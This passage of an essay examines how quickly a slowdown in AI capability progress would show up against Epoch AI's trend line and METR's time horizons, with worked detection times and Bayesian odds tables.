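Recent data can also make progress look slower or faster than it is. METR's 80% horizon was hardly longer for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 than for Claude Opus 4.5 four months earlier. Some people who looked at the 80% chart in early 2026 concluded that progress after o3 had returned to its older, slower pace. In April, the early version of Claude Mythos Preview roughly doubled the record. But a single strong model doesn't establish a new trend either. dprkay found that part of Anthropic's speedup may have been a one-off jump.

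### How soon a slowdown would appear

Even if a method's record is too short to show its limits, researchers can detect a slowdown just by checking whether new models fall short of the earlier trend.

Suppose that capability is exactly on the trend line from Epoch AI at the end of 2026, and that growth then falls from 14 points a year to 6, the average for models without reasoning training. The gap between new models and the line would grow by 8 points a year. Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next record extends about 3.7 points below the line at that date, so a typical new record would fall to the bottom of it after

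3.7 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.46 years, or about five and a half months.

The interval also widens over time, because predictions further ahead are less certain. Its lower edge rises by about 12.8 points a year, compared with 14.2 for the line itself. Allowing for this delays detection somewhat:

| Growth after the change | If the interval stays the same width | If it keeps widening |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year | 11 months | 16 months |
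| 6 points a year | 5.6 months | 6.6 months |
| None | 3.2 months | 3.5 months |

A mild slowdown could therefore go unnoticed for more than a year. In a complete stall, no model would set a new record, but three and a half months without one would not be convincing evidence of a stall. Almost 15 weeks passed between the records set by o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the trend continued afterward.

METR's time horizon would not show a slowdown much earlier. If the doubling time lengthened from 3.6 months to seven, the horizon would double about 1.6 fewer times a year. The lower end of the interval for Mythos Preview was half the central estimate, or one doubling below it, and the slowdown would take about seven and a half months to produce a gap that large.

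One disappointing model is weak evidence of a slowdown because 5% of new records should fall below a 90% interval even if nothing has changed. Someone who thinks the method has plenty of room left because it is new should start with a low probability of a slowdown, and so need more evidence to accept one.

In the example above, once growth has been 6 points a year for about six and a half months, half of new records would fall below the interval. Each such record is then ten times more likely after a slowdown than without one. If *n* records in a row fall below it,

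odds of a slowdown = starting odds × (0.50 ÷ 0.05)ⁿ

| Starting probability of a slowdown | After one low record | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% | over 99% |

After one low record, people could reasonably disagree about whether progress had slowed, with those who had more faith in the young method being more doubtful. After three low records, they should nearly agree. From September 2024 to June 2026, a model set a new record about every seven and a half weeks. If that pace continued, the second and third low records would take another three and a half months, and the evidence would be strong about ten months after the slowdown began.

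The table overstates the certainty because the records all depend on the same trend line and index. If Epoch had made the line slightly too steep, every model would tend to fall short of it. Three versions of one company's model released within a month would count for little more than one. Records from several companies, along with a similar change in time horizons, would be much more convincing. Both measures could still miss a slowdown in everyday professional work, where Hong found that even the two models at the top of the index did not meet Epoch's standard.

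The wait could also be longer because Fable 5.2 is so far above the line. If its score of 174 held and growth slowed to 6 points a year from its release, a typical new record would not fall below Epoch's September interval until spring 2028. Researchers could notice a slowdown sooner by measuring how much each new model improves on Fable 5.2's score, but they would be judging the trend from only a handful of models.
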